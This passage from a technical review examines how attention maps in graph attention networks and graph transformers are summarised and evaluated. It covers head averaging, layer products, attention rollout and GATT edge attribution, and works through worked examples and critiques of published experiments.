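Shirzad and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their model limits attention to the edges of the graph, with or without extra random edges. They trained it 100 times at each of several widths (the length of a node's representation), from 4 to 64, on two data sets. They then measured how far the attention weights at each width were from those at width 64, and did the same for two artificial baselines: equal weights for all neighbours, and weights computed from random scores between −8 and 8. Even at width 4, the attention weights were much closer to those at width 64 than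 either baseline was. They also used a narrow network's attention to choose which edges a larger model should keep. On a graph of computer products, this gave an accuracy of 91.09 per cent, against 86.65 per cent for edges chosen uniformly at random.

This is better evidence of learned structure than a heat map, since the pattern recurs across training runs and differs from both baselines. But random scores differ from an untrained network's scores, which depend on the node features. Two networks with different random parameters could produce similar scores just because their node features are the same.

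Comparison with an untrained model matters more for deeper layers. Kim and Oh calculated how much the attention scores vary in a GAT layer with random parameters. For the original GAT score, the variance depends only on the size of the representations. For a dot product (theirs uses one shared matrix and no scaling), it also grows with the similarity between the two nodes' representations, which tends to increase with depth. More variable scores make the softmax more selective, so a deep layer can concentrate its attention on a few neighbours before training.

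## Averaging attention over heads and layers

The usual summary of a model's attention is the averaged map, the mean over all heads and layers. It treats heads and layers alike, although heads in the same layer process the same input in parallel, while each layer processes the previous layer's output. Averaging over heads can hide what each head does, and averaging over layers loses their order and therefore the routes information takes through intermediate nodes.

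### What an average over heads hides

Suppose a layer has two heads and the graph has three nodes. In one head, node 1 attends only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0). In the other, it attends only to node 3, so its row is (0, 0, 1). The mean of the two rows is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Two identical heads that each split node 1's attention equally between nodes 1 and 3 have the same mean.

The two layers compute different things. Suppose the value vectors are single numbers, 2 for node 1 and 5 for node 3 in both heads. The specialised heads pass on 2 and 5 separately, so later parts of the model can compare them or ignore one. The mixed heads both pass on 3.5, and nothing later in the model can recover the 2 and the 5.

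The general condition follows from how a layer combines its heads. Write $A_h$ for the attention map of head *h*, *X* for the node representations, and $M_h$ for the combined effect of that head's value matrix and its share of the output matrix. The attention step then adds

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h X M_h$$

to the representations. If $M_h$ is the same matrix *M* for all *H* heads, this sum is $H\bar{A}XM$, where $\bar{A}$ is the mean map, and the average describes the attention step exactly. Averaging is also harmless if all the maps are the same. Otherwise, two layers with the same average can give different outputs.

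### Correlations between heads

El and colleagues justify averaging over heads with evidence that heads behave alike. They trained models with one layer and two heads, and plotted the weight each pair of nodes receives from one head against its weight from the other. The correlation was strongly positive for masked attention on citation networks and weaker on networks where neighbouring nodes tend to have different labels. It was weakest for unrestricted global attention, but never negative. They took this to mean that heads learn "complementary rather than competing patterns", and that a simple mean loses no important signal.

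A strong positive correlation between heads supports averaging them, though it suggests that they duplicate rather than complement each other. The absence of negative correlations is much weaker evidence, because in a large graph even heads with nothing in common have a correlation near zero. If every node puts all its attention on a single node in each of two heads, and never on the same node in both, the heads are completely specialised. Yet their correlation over all pairs of nodes is only −1/(*n* − 1), or about −0.001 in a graph of 1,000 nodes.

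Attention heads in the same layer can have correlations near zero. For the 2025 master's thesis *Towards interpretability of local and global attention in urban spatial graphs*, Carotti trained GATs, global transformers and hybrids of the two on city maps, with two layers of four heads each. The local part was GATv2 and the global part was Performer, whose attention maps Carotti reconstructed after training. In a hybrid that combines both parts in every layer, the average correlation between local heads was about 99 per cent. Between global heads it was about 31 per cent in the first layer and 10 per cent in the second, and some pairs had correlations of zero or below. Carotti interprets the fall between layers as growing specialisation.

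The 99 per cent may owe a good deal to the mask. All local heads have zeros at the same places, and if the calculation covers every pair of nodes, those shared zeros count as agreement. Let *p* be the share of entries that the mask allows, and let *μ* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of the weights at those entries, taken to be equal for both heads. If the two heads have correlation *ρ* at the allowed entries, their correlation over the whole map is

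$$r = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2 + (1-p)\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2 + (1-p)\,\mu^2}.$$

In one of Carotti's two tasks the nodes are hexagonal map cells. In a map of 1,000 cells, where each cell attends to itself and six neighbours, *p* is 0.007 and *μ* is 1/7. If the weights vary by 10 per cent around their mean and the two heads vary independently, so that *ρ* is 0, the correlation over the whole attention map is still 0.99. With a variation of 50 per cent it is 0.80.

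Heads that learned the same preferences could therefore produce a figure of 99 per cent, but so could heads that learned almost none. In either case, averaging loses little information because all the maps are nearly the same. But the difference between 99 and 31 per cent is weak evidence of how differently local and global heads learn. Calculating the local correlation over edges only, after subtracting the uniform weight for each node, would make the comparison fairer.

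The same effect may explain part of the ordering that El and colleagues found, because their masked heads have zeros in the same positions, their distance-biased heads share a bias, and their unrestricted heads share neither.

### Taking the maximum instead of the mean

Because of the low correlations, Carotti replaced the plain mean with a correlation-aware rule. For two heads *i* and *j* of the same layer,

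$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(A_i + A_j) & \text{if their correlation is at least } 0.5,\\ \max(A_i, A_j) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. The purpose is to keep a strong weight that only one head has, which the mean would halve.

The maximum does not keep the row sums at 1. For two rows *a* and *b* that each sum to 1,

$$\sum_j \max(a_j, b_j) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |a_j - b_j| ,$$

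so the sum exceeds 1 whenever the rows differ, and reaches 2 when they have no node in common. The specialised heads from the earlier example give (1, 0, 1). Carotti reports checking that all matrices had rows summing to 1, but mentions rescaling only for the step that keeps each node's largest weights. For the merged maps to pass that check, a rescaling must also follow the maximum.

Rescaling defeats much of the purpose of taking the maximum. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is the plain mean. The two rules agree whenever the heads have no overlap, which is where the case against averaging is strongest. They differ when the heads partly overlap. For example, the rows (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) have a mean of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and a rescaled maximum of (0.375, 0.25, 0.375). Both heads give the middle node a weight of 0.4, but it has the largest weight in the mean and the smallest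 in the rescaled maximum.

Without rescaling, rows on which the heads disagree would have more weight in every later multiplication. The rule also merges only two heads at a time. Merging four well-correlated heads one after another gives the last head half of the total weight and the first two an eighth each, so the result depends on the order.

Carotti applies the same rule to merge the local and global maps of a hybrid layer. For the same 1,000 hexagonal cells, with uniform attention in both branches, the local weights are 1/7 on seven nodes and the global weights are 1/1,000 on all nodes. The two maps are poorly correlated, so the rule takes the maximum. After rescaling, almost exactly half of each row lies on the cell and its neighbours and half on the rest of the city. The rule would produce the same split even if one branch added a hundred times as much to the node representations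 as the other, because the attention maps don't show the size of each branch's output.

Research on vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, offers other alternatives to simple averaging. *There is More to Attention* (2025) points out that heads with nearly flat maps dilute the signal of strong heads. Its method multiplies the maps of successive layers separately for each head, keeps only weights well above that head's average, and only then combines the heads by a mean or a maximum. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight each head.

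Keeping heads apart across layers has a problem of its own. The output matrix mixes the heads after every layer, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next. Multiplying the mean maps of two layers gives

$$\bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1 = \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{g=1}^{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{2,g}A_{1,h},$$

which covers every combination of heads with equal weight. The separate products cover only combinations in which the head number stays the same. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, these are 12 combinations out of about nine trillion.

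### Combining layers: a three-node case

Once a rule has reduced each layer to one map, the layers remain to be combined. A case with three nodes and two layers shows how much the choice matters. In layer 1, node 2 attends to node 3 and the other two nodes attend to themselves. In layer 2, node 1 attends to node 2 and the other two attend to themselves:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

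Information from node 3 reaches node 2 in the first layer and node 1 in the second. Three common rules give the following rows for node 1:

| Rule | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, (A₁ + A₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layer product, A₂A₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention rollout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The plain mean shows no attention from node 1 to node 3, although node 3's information reaches node 1 through node 2. The mean would also be the same if the two layers were swapped. Node 1 would then attend to node 2 before node 2 had received any information from node 3, so node 3 could not influence node 1.

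### The layer product

El and colleagues average attention maps over heads but multiply them in order across layers, because the weights in the first and second layers of their models were less strongly correlated than the weights of two heads. They call the result an Attention Graph. If node *i* attends to node *j* in layer 2, it indirectly attends to everything *j* attended to in layer 1, and the product sums these indirect weights over all intermediate nodes.

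Multiplying attention matrices across layers makes the same model look less local than averaging them does. In a two-layer GAT, the product has positive weights between nodes up to two hops apart, while the mean is zero beyond one hop. Readers comparing two GAT heat maps need to know which method produced each.

The product of the layers' attention matrices leaves out the residual connection. In the three-node case, it gives node 1 no weight on itself, even though the residual connection carries node 1's representation forward. The product can also miss direct attention between neighbors. In a two-layer model on the path A–B–C, if no node attends to itself, A attends only to B, and B splits its attention equally between A and C. A's row in the product is then (0.5, 0, 0.5), which gives B zero weight although A attends directly to B in both layers.

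### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction for the residual connection. If an attention step adds $AX$ to the old representations *X*, the result is $(A + I)X$, where *I* is the identity matrix. Dividing by 2 makes the rows sum to 1 again, and the maps multiply as before:

$$R = \hat{A}_L\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I .$$

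This calculation is called attention rollout, and *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes it as a sum over paths. A path from an input node to an output node passes through one node in each layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. Each entry in *R* is the sum of the weights of all paths between its two nodes. In the three-node case, node 1 keeps half of its own representation in layer 2 and takes half from node 2. After layer 1, node 2 is half itself and half node 3, so nodes 2 and 3 each contribute 0.25 to node 1.

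Rollout matches the actual computation under the strict assumptions that the value vectors equal the representations and the layer does nothing else. In that case, node 1 becomes $2x_1$ after the first layer and node 2 becomes $x_2 + x_3$. After the second layer, node 1 is $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, which has the proportions 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the value vectors are only a tenth as large, the result is $1.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.01x_3$, and the proportions are about 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01, although the attention maps are the same. Giving the residual connection equal weight therefore assumes that the value vectors are as large as the representations, which cannot be checked from the maps.

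*BiScale-GTR* (2026), a graph transformer that divides each molecule into fragments, averages the heads, applies rollout, and takes the fragments' scores from the row of a summary token. It then maps the scores back to the atoms to colour a drawing of the molecule. *GMAR* writes rollout with $A + I$ without dividing by 2, which doubles every row sum in each layer but leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged.

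Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text transformer, with six layers of eight heads, that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then correlated the ranking of words by this change with their ranking by attention. They averaged the heads in each layer "for simplicity". The table gives the mean rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

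| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of that layer alone | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest flow from each input to the output. By the last layer, both methods did far better than that layer's own weights. However, the plain weights of the first layer did nearly as well as the full rollout, 0.69 against 0.71. In the first layer each position holds only its own word, so a weight there refers directly to an input. Later layers attend to mixtures of words, and rollout is used to estimate what those mixtures contain.

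None of the methods worked well on a larger pretrained sentiment model. The rank correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because approximating information flow with attention weights involves many simplifying assumptions.

### Why deep products look alike in every row

Multiplying many attention maps together tends to make all rows of the product the same. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if at least two rows have no weight in common. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, treating each measurement as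 a token. Any token can attend to any other, as in global attention on a graph.

The table compares their results with the coefficient for completely uniform attention. In that case, each layer's map in the rollout is half identity and half uniform, so the differences between rows halve with every layer, and the coefficient after *L* layers is 0.5 to the power *L*.

| Layers | Trained models | Uniform attention |
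|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The trained models stay within a factor of two of the uniform case at all four depths. Most of the convergence therefore comes from the rollout formula and would occur even in a model that had learned no preferences. The rollout maps differed enormously between depths, even though the models all explained between 69 and 70 per cent of the variation in age.

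When all rows are alike, a heat map has vertical stripes and shows only how the total weight divides among the columns. Training affects this division. Biccari and colleagues summed the absolute differences between the common row and a uniform one, and got 0.13 to 0.16 for trained models and about 0.02 for untrained ones. A sum of 0.15 means that 7.5 per cent of the weight falls on different tokens than under uniform attention. Their maps therefore contain a faint learned pattern in which tokens receive attention overall, rather than in which token attends to which.

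Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout's ranking of the measurements with that of a gradient-based method that estimates each input's contribution to the prediction. On average, the two methods shared between half and three quarters of their top six measurements, but the rank correlation over all 72 was close to zero. They therefore present rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the prediction.

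### GATT: weighting each edge by its route to the target

The rules so far produce a weight for each pair of nodes. For a GAT, one may instead want to score how much each edge of the graph contributes to the prediction for a particular node. Earlier work usually used the averaged map for this, which gives an edge the same score whichever node's prediction is being explained. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed GATT, which takes the target node into account, in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*.

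GATT starts from the computation tree of the target. The target is the root, the nodes it attends to in the last layer are its children, and the nodes that those attend to in the layer before are the next generation. An edge near the target can occur several times in the tree, while an edge at the limit of the model's reach occurs only in the lowest generation. GATT multiplies the attention weight at each occurrence by all the weights on the way up to the root, and adds the results. For target *v* and an edge along which node *j* attends to node *i*, the score in a model with *L* layers is

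$$\phi^{v}_{i \to j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\left[A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_{m+1}\right]_{vj}\,[A_m]_{ji},$$

where the product in brackets is the identity matrix when *m* equals *L*. The second factor is the weight on the edge in layer *m*, and the first is the share of node *j*'s output from that layer that reaches the target.

Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer GAT, using node 27 as the target and node 40 as its neighbour. Node 27 gives node 40 a weight of 0.9 in layer 1 and 0.25 in layer 2. It also gives itself a weight of 0.25 in layer 2, so only a quarter of the layer 1 contribution carries through layer 2. The score is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. The plain mean would be 0.575, because it counts the 0.9 as if layer 2 did not weaken it.

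In the three-node case with node 1 as the target, GATT assigns a score of 1 to both the edge from node 3 to node 2 and the edge from node 2 to node 1, and 0 to everything else. It thus recovers the whole route, whereas the layer product shows only the starting point. GATT does not add an identity matrix for the residual connection, which is correct for the GAT layers that Shin and colleagues describe, because those layers have no residual connection and instead carry each node's own features forward through its attention weight on itself.

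### Tests of GATT against the averaged map

Shin and colleagues tested both kinds of score by intervention. They trained GATs and GATv2s with one head and two or three layers on seven data sets, and picked 100 target nodes at random in each. They took each edge that can affect a target, one at a time, set its attention score to zero before the softmax, and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the correlation between this fall and the edge's score. Arxiv is a large citation network.

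| Data set and layers | GAT, GATT | GAT, averaged map | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Arxiv, 2 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Wisconsin, 2 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For the original GAT, averaging does much worse than GATT, although both methods use the same attention weights. Averaging fails mainly because it does not distinguish an edge next to the target from one as far away as the model can reach. A variant of GATT that adds up the weights at every occurrence of an edge, without multiplying by the weights along the rest of the route, reached 0.77 on Cora with two layers. With three layers it fell to 0.64 while the full method stayed at 0.86, so the route weights matter more in deeper models.

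These results do not show how much the learned weights contribute. GAT weights on Cora are close to uniform within each neighbourhood, as earlier studies found, and GATT with exactly uniform weights would still rank edges by how many routes lead from them to the target. Shin and colleagues compared GATT with random scores, which had correlations near zero, but a uniform baseline in the same formula would be more informative. If its correlations also reached about 0.8, the computation tree would explain GATT's result, rather than attention.

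The correlations also depend heavily on the few edges with large effects. On Arxiv, the two-layer GAT's correlation drops from 0.78 to 0.26 when it is computed on ranks instead of values. GATT finds the most important edges there but orders the rest poorly.

For GATv2, GATT predicts the size of the effects badly on every data set. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to the original GAT's static attention, which makes its weights more predictable. The intervention may also contribute, because setting a score to zero does not remove an edge and can even strengthen it. If a node has two neighbours with scores of −1 and 1, the first has a weight of 0.12, and changing its score to zero raises that weight to 0.27. Such changes stay small in the original GAT, which shrinks negative scores, but they can be larger in GATv2, whose final scores can be strongly negative.

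GATT did better for GATv2 on the coarser question of whether the intervention changes the predicted class. Shin and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that an edge whose change alters the prediction scores higher than one whose change does not. For the two-layer GATv2 on Cora, GATT reached 0.96 and the averaged map 0.62, where chance is 0.5.

They ran a similar test on whole graphs, adding up the edge scores over all target nodes. For a GAT that classifies molecules as mutagenic or not, GATT had an AUROC of 0.87. The averaged map had 0.47, slightly worse than random scores at 0.49.

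### More heads in the same test

Most of these experiments used one head, so Shin and colleagues also trained GATs with up to eight and averaged the heads in each layer before applying GATT. In two-layer models, the correlation hardly changed on Cora and Citeseer. In three-layer models, going from one head to eight lowered it from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora, from 0.87 to 0.66 on Citeseer and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed, another citation network. Shin and colleagues suggest that some heads don't help the model. Averaging gives those heads as much weight as the others, and the error can build up when attention is multiplied across layers. The eight-head models were trained separately, though, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

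In another experiment, they calculated the scores from only one head per layer in three-layer GATs with four heads. Different choices of heads gave almost the same correlation with the measured effects, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0003. They concluded that the heads are probably very similar, which would agree with Carotti's 99 per cent. But heads with different weights could also give equally good scores if most of the correlation comes from the number of routes, which is the same for every head.

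### Recovering known explanations

Shin and colleagues compared edge scores with the edges that should matter by design in two artificial data sets. BA-Shapes is a random network of 300 nodes with 80 small house-shaped groups attached. The model has to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or not in a house at all, and the correct edges are those of the house. In Infection, a few nodes of a random network are infected, and the model has to predict how far each node is from the nearest infected one. The correct edges are those on the shortest path between the two, and the evaluation covers only nodes with a single such path.

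The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a correct edge scores higher than an incorrect one, for three-layer models. Saliency uses gradients, GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction, and FastDnX explains a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

| | GATT | Averaged map | Saliency | GNNExplainer | FastDnX | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-Shapes | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
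| GAT, Infection | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| GATv2, BA-Shapes | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| GATv2, Infection | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

GATT beats the averaged map in every row of the table, and on Infection it beats all the other methods. GATv2 classified 99.9 per cent of the Infection test nodes correctly, against 92.7 per cent for the GAT, so it must have used the infection path or something equivalent. Yet its averaged attention picked out the path no better than chance.

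BA-Shapes is a weaker test, because the model may not use the house that the data set's designers had in mind. The node features encode how many neighbours each node has, so a model may be able to recognise some positions without using the entire house. Shin and colleagues also note that GATT favours edges close to the target even within a house.

These tests all concern local attention. Shin and colleagues exclude graph transformers, where every node attends to every other node in every layer, so proximity in the graph no longer determines how often an edge occurs in the tree. The formula would still work on global attention maps, but GATT would lose most of the advantage it gains from counting occurrences.

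### What all of these rules leave out

Every rule in this section uses only attention weights. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as a simplified model that keeps the attention steps, replaces the residual connections with identity matrices and omits everything else. The layer product and GATT also fit this description, except that they leave out the identity matrices. Biccari and colleagues list the missing parts as the value and output matrices, the normalisation of representations between steps, and the feed-forward layers (multilayer perceptrons).

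Multiplying attention maps across layers treats each node as passing on what it received in the same proportions. But the feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so they can discard a neighbour's contribution or pass it on only if another feature is present. El and colleagues acknowledge that matrix multiplication may miss such interactions, and that merging all heads and layers into one table may oversimplify the model.

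Value vectors can also cancel each other, whereas attention weights are never negative and can only add up. If a node attends only to itself and its value vector is the exact opposite of its representation, the attention step and the residual connection sum to zero. Rollout gives that node a weight of 1 on itself, although nothing of its old representation remains. (How the size of value vectors changes the picture comes up later.)

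In a hybrid, the rules also omit message passing. A GraphGPS layer also counts the old representation twice, once for each branch. Even under rollout's own assumptions, the right map for the attention branch would then be $(2I + A)/3$, which changes node 1's row in the three-node case from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.67, 0.22, 0.11). This map still ignores what the message-passing branch carries along the edges. Carotti's merged map includes the local branch, but only where that branch has its own attention weights, as a GAT does. Many hybrids use message-passing layers without attention, so they have no local map to merge.

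## Checking attention maps against a known structure

When a graph is known, researchers can score an attention map against it instead of judging the map by eye. Agreement with relations the model never received, such as contacts in a folded protein, is better evidence of learning than agreement with the input graph, because the architecture alone may make the map match its input.

### Thresholded maps and the input graph

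El and colleagues compared attention maps with the input graph on seven networks whose nodes the model has to classify. Cora and Citeseer are citation networks of papers, classified by research topic. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of Wikipedia articles joined by hyperlinks, classified by monthly traffic. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin consist of university web pages, classified by type. In all seven, the node features record which words or nouns occur in the text. In the citation networks, 74 to 81 per cent of edges join nodes of the same class, compared with 11 to 24 per cent in the other five.

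They trained four kinds of model on each network. Two restrict attention to neighbours, one with fixed weights and one with learned weights. The other two use global attention, one with a bias towards nearby nodes and one without. The models have one or two layers and one or two heads.

To compare a map with the graph, El and colleagues averaged the heads, multiplied the layers, and turned every weight above a threshold into an edge. They did not choose the threshold that gave the best F1 score. They chose the one that made the number of edges roughly equal to the number in the true graph. If *P* entries pass the threshold, the graph has *E* edges, and *T* entries are in both, then

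$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{P+E},$$

which is simply the share of true edges recovered when *P* equals *E*. The table gives the lowest and highest values over the four combinations of layers and heads, in per cent.

| | F1, with distance bias | F1, no bias | Accuracy, with distance bias | Accuracy, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 37–62 | 0.13–0.38 | 84–87 | 69 |
| Citeseer | 28–42 | 0.13–0.69 | 74–75 | 69 |
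| Chameleon | 28–59 | 0.39–1.24 | 57–63 | 49–50 |
| Squirrel | 49–86 | 0.07–0.51 | 40–44 | 35–36 |
| Cornell | 44–61 | 0.21–1.25 | 62–67 | 69–72 |
| Texas | 45–58 | 0.61–3.69 | 73–78 | 75–79 |
| Wisconsin | 41–59 | 0.95–1.48 | 76–80 | 80–81 |

El and colleagues conclude that the biased models partly recover the graph and the unbiased ones do not. They add that both reach comparable accuracy on networks where neighbours tend to differ in class, so the two must solve the task differently.

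The accuracies are comparable only on the three web-page networks. On Chameleon and Squirrel, where neighbours also tend to differ in class, the biased models are 5 to 13 points ahead. The web-page networks are small. Cornell and Texas have 183 pages each, with about 55 used for testing, so misclassifying one more page lowers accuracy by nearly two points. The accuracies also vary between runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 10 points.

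### The unbiased models never receive the graph

The unbiased models have no mask or distance bias, and El and colleagues describe no positional encoding for them, so their only input is a set of word lists. Rewiring all the citations in Cora would therefore change the F1 score but not the attention map.

These models don't receive the graph as input, so their low scores don't show that they learned to depart from it. Their maps could match the graph only to the extent that the words on two pages predict whether a link joins them. The accuracies are consistent with this. On Cora, the unbiased models stay at 69 per cent regardless of the number of layers and heads, while every model that receives the citations reaches at least 84 per cent. On the web-page networks, where links are weak evidence of a page's class, models that use only the words do as well as those that also receive the links,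 or slightly better.

A fairer test of whether global attention recovers the graph would give the model positional encodings computed from the edges. The model would then have information about the graph's structure, and whether the attention weights reflected it would depend on training.

### What chance would score

An F1 score below 4 per cent is low, but chance is even lower because these graphs are so sparse. Cora has 10,556 non-zero entries (about two per citation) among 7.3 million. Picking the same number of entries at random would recover 0.14 per cent of the non-zero ones, and calling every pair an edge would give an F1 score of 0.29 per cent. The last two columns below follow from the node and edge counts that El and colleagues list.

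| | Best F1 without bias | Random pairs, same number | Every pair an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Citeseer | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Chameleon | 1.24 | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| Squirrel | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| Cornell | 1.25 | 0.89 | 1.76 |
| Texas | 3.69 | 0.97 | 1.92 |
| Wisconsin | 1.48 | 0.82 | 1.62 |

On four of the seven networks, even the best unbiased model scores below a rule that labels every pair an edge. Citeseer stands out for its high score, more than eight times the random score, perhaps because papers that cite each other tend to share words. On Texas, the best score corresponds to about 12 correct edges, compared with 3 expected by chance, and one heavily attended page with many links could account for the difference.

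The threshold search can also be too coarse. El and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.001, but uniform attention on Cora gives each node a weight of only 0.00037. A threshold of 0 makes every pair an edge, because softmax weights are always positive. The next threshold, 0.001, is 2.7 times the uniform weight. If attention is close to uniform, the search can therefore keep only all pairs or almost none.

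Squirrel has 5,201 nodes, so the first step is more than five times the uniform weight. The one-layer models without bias scored 0.07 per cent on Squirrel, less than a tenth of chance. A threshold that let through about 10,000 entries instead of the intended 217,000 would give that score even if those entries were no worse than random. The uniform weight is 0.004 to 0.005 on the web-page networks, so the steps are less of a concern there.

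A single threshold for the whole map also favours columns for nodes that receive heavy attention from all others. The unbiased models have a few such nodes, which El and colleagues call reference nodes. The 10,556 entries kept for Cora would fill about four columns, so four reference nodes could take up all of them. The score would then be close to chance even if attention in the rest of the map clearly favoured neighbours.

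Another measurement in the same paper makes a strong hidden preference for neighbours unlikely. El and colleagues divided the mean weight on non-neighbours by the mean weight on neighbours, counting the node itself as a neighbour. Uniform attention gives a ratio of 1, and the unbiased models ranged from 0.55 to 1.28. The ratio for Citeseer was below 1 in all four configurations, but a node there has fewer than three neighbours on average, so the weight it gives itself strongly affects the neighbour mean. If each node gave itself four times the uniform weight, the ratio would fall to 0.55 without any preference for real neighbours.

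### What the distance bias contributes

In the biased models, the inverse of the path length $d_{ij}$ between two nodes brings the graph into the attention formula:

$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(s_{ij} + \frac{1}{d_{ij}}\right).$$

The bias multiplies a neighbour's weight by 2.72, that of a node two hops away by 1.65, and that of a node three hops away by 1.40. If the learned scores $s_{ij}$ were all equal, every neighbour would have a higher weight than every non-neighbour in its row, and a sufficiently fine threshold would recover the graph almost perfectly. A model that had learned nothing about which nodes to attend to could therefore score close to 100 per cent. Learned scores that ignore the graph would lower this result, so the reported 28 to 86 per cent cannot count as a sign of learned structure.

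The effect of adding a second head supports the same conclusion. In one-layer models, it raised the F1 score on six of the seven networks, for example from 47 to 62 per cent on Cora. El and colleagues suggest that averaging over heads reduces noise. But the two heads share the distance bias and differ only in their learned scores, so averaging may be reducing the learned part.

However, the printed formula can't be the whole explanation. With equal scores, a non-neighbour would get at least 1/2.72, or 37 per cent, of a neighbour's weight, but El and colleagues report ratios between 0 and 0.03 for the biased models. Learned scores are unlikely to explain such a large preference, because in a one-layer model they depend only on the words, and the unbiased models have the same words but show no comparable preference.

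The bias may have been larger in the code than in the formula, or the value for a node's distance to itself may have contributed, since self-weights count towards the neighbourhood. A large self-weight could produce a ratio near zero, but it cannot explain the F1 scores because it would not lift real neighbours above the threshold. Running the same comparison on untrained models with the same bias would show how much of the score was present before training.

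### The diagonal in the biased models

The thresholded maps of the biased models have a clear diagonal, especially in the two-layer models. El and colleagues take this to mean that nodes attend mainly to themselves, and that the models may classify a page by its own words rather than those of its neighbours.

The path length from a node to itself is 0, so the formula asks for 1/0 on the diagonal. El and colleagues do not state which value they used instead, and the diagonal depends heavily on it. Take a network of 183 nodes, the size of Cornell and Texas, and a node with 4 neighbours, 12 nodes at two hops and 166 at three. With all learned scores equal, its weights would be:

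| Bias of a node towards itself | Weight on itself | Weight on each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 36% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.01% |

If the value is 0 or 1, a strong diagonal would have to come from training, but if it is 5 or more, the diagonal would be present before training.

Multiplying the layers' attention maps can also create a diagonal. Suppose each node in a ring of ten gives half of its attention to each of its two neighbours and none to itself, in both layers. Half of the two-step routes from a node lead back to it, so the product has 0.5 on the diagonal, 0.25 for each of the two nodes two hops away, and 0 for the neighbours. The product's F1 score against the ring is zero, even though each layer's map matches the ring perfectly.

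This may be why adding a second layer lowered the biased models' F1 score in 13 of 14 comparisons. El and colleagues attribute the drop to more complex information flow in deeper models, but the multiplication alone could cause it. A full diagonal also takes up some of the places allowed for edges. On the Texas dataset, it would fill 183 of 325 places and limit the F1 score to about 44 per cent. The two-layer models scored slightly higher, at 45 and 47 per cent, which is possible because the threshold only approximately matches the number of edges.

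To test whether the models' predictions depend on each page's own words, one could cut off all attention between different nodes and see whether accuracy falls.

### Interactions planted in tabular data

The input graph may not be the right reference for a model's attention. On the web-page networks, for example, a classifier can do well without the links. A better reference would be a set of relations that generated the data and that the model has to infer.

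Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, built such a test from six artificial tables of ten columns each. The nodes are the columns, and the model predicts one column from the others. An edge joins two columns if they are still dependent once the values of all the other columns are known. For three tables, the researchers drew a random graph and sampled rows from a normal distribution consistent with it. For the other three, they computed each column from others using nonlinear formulas and added noise.

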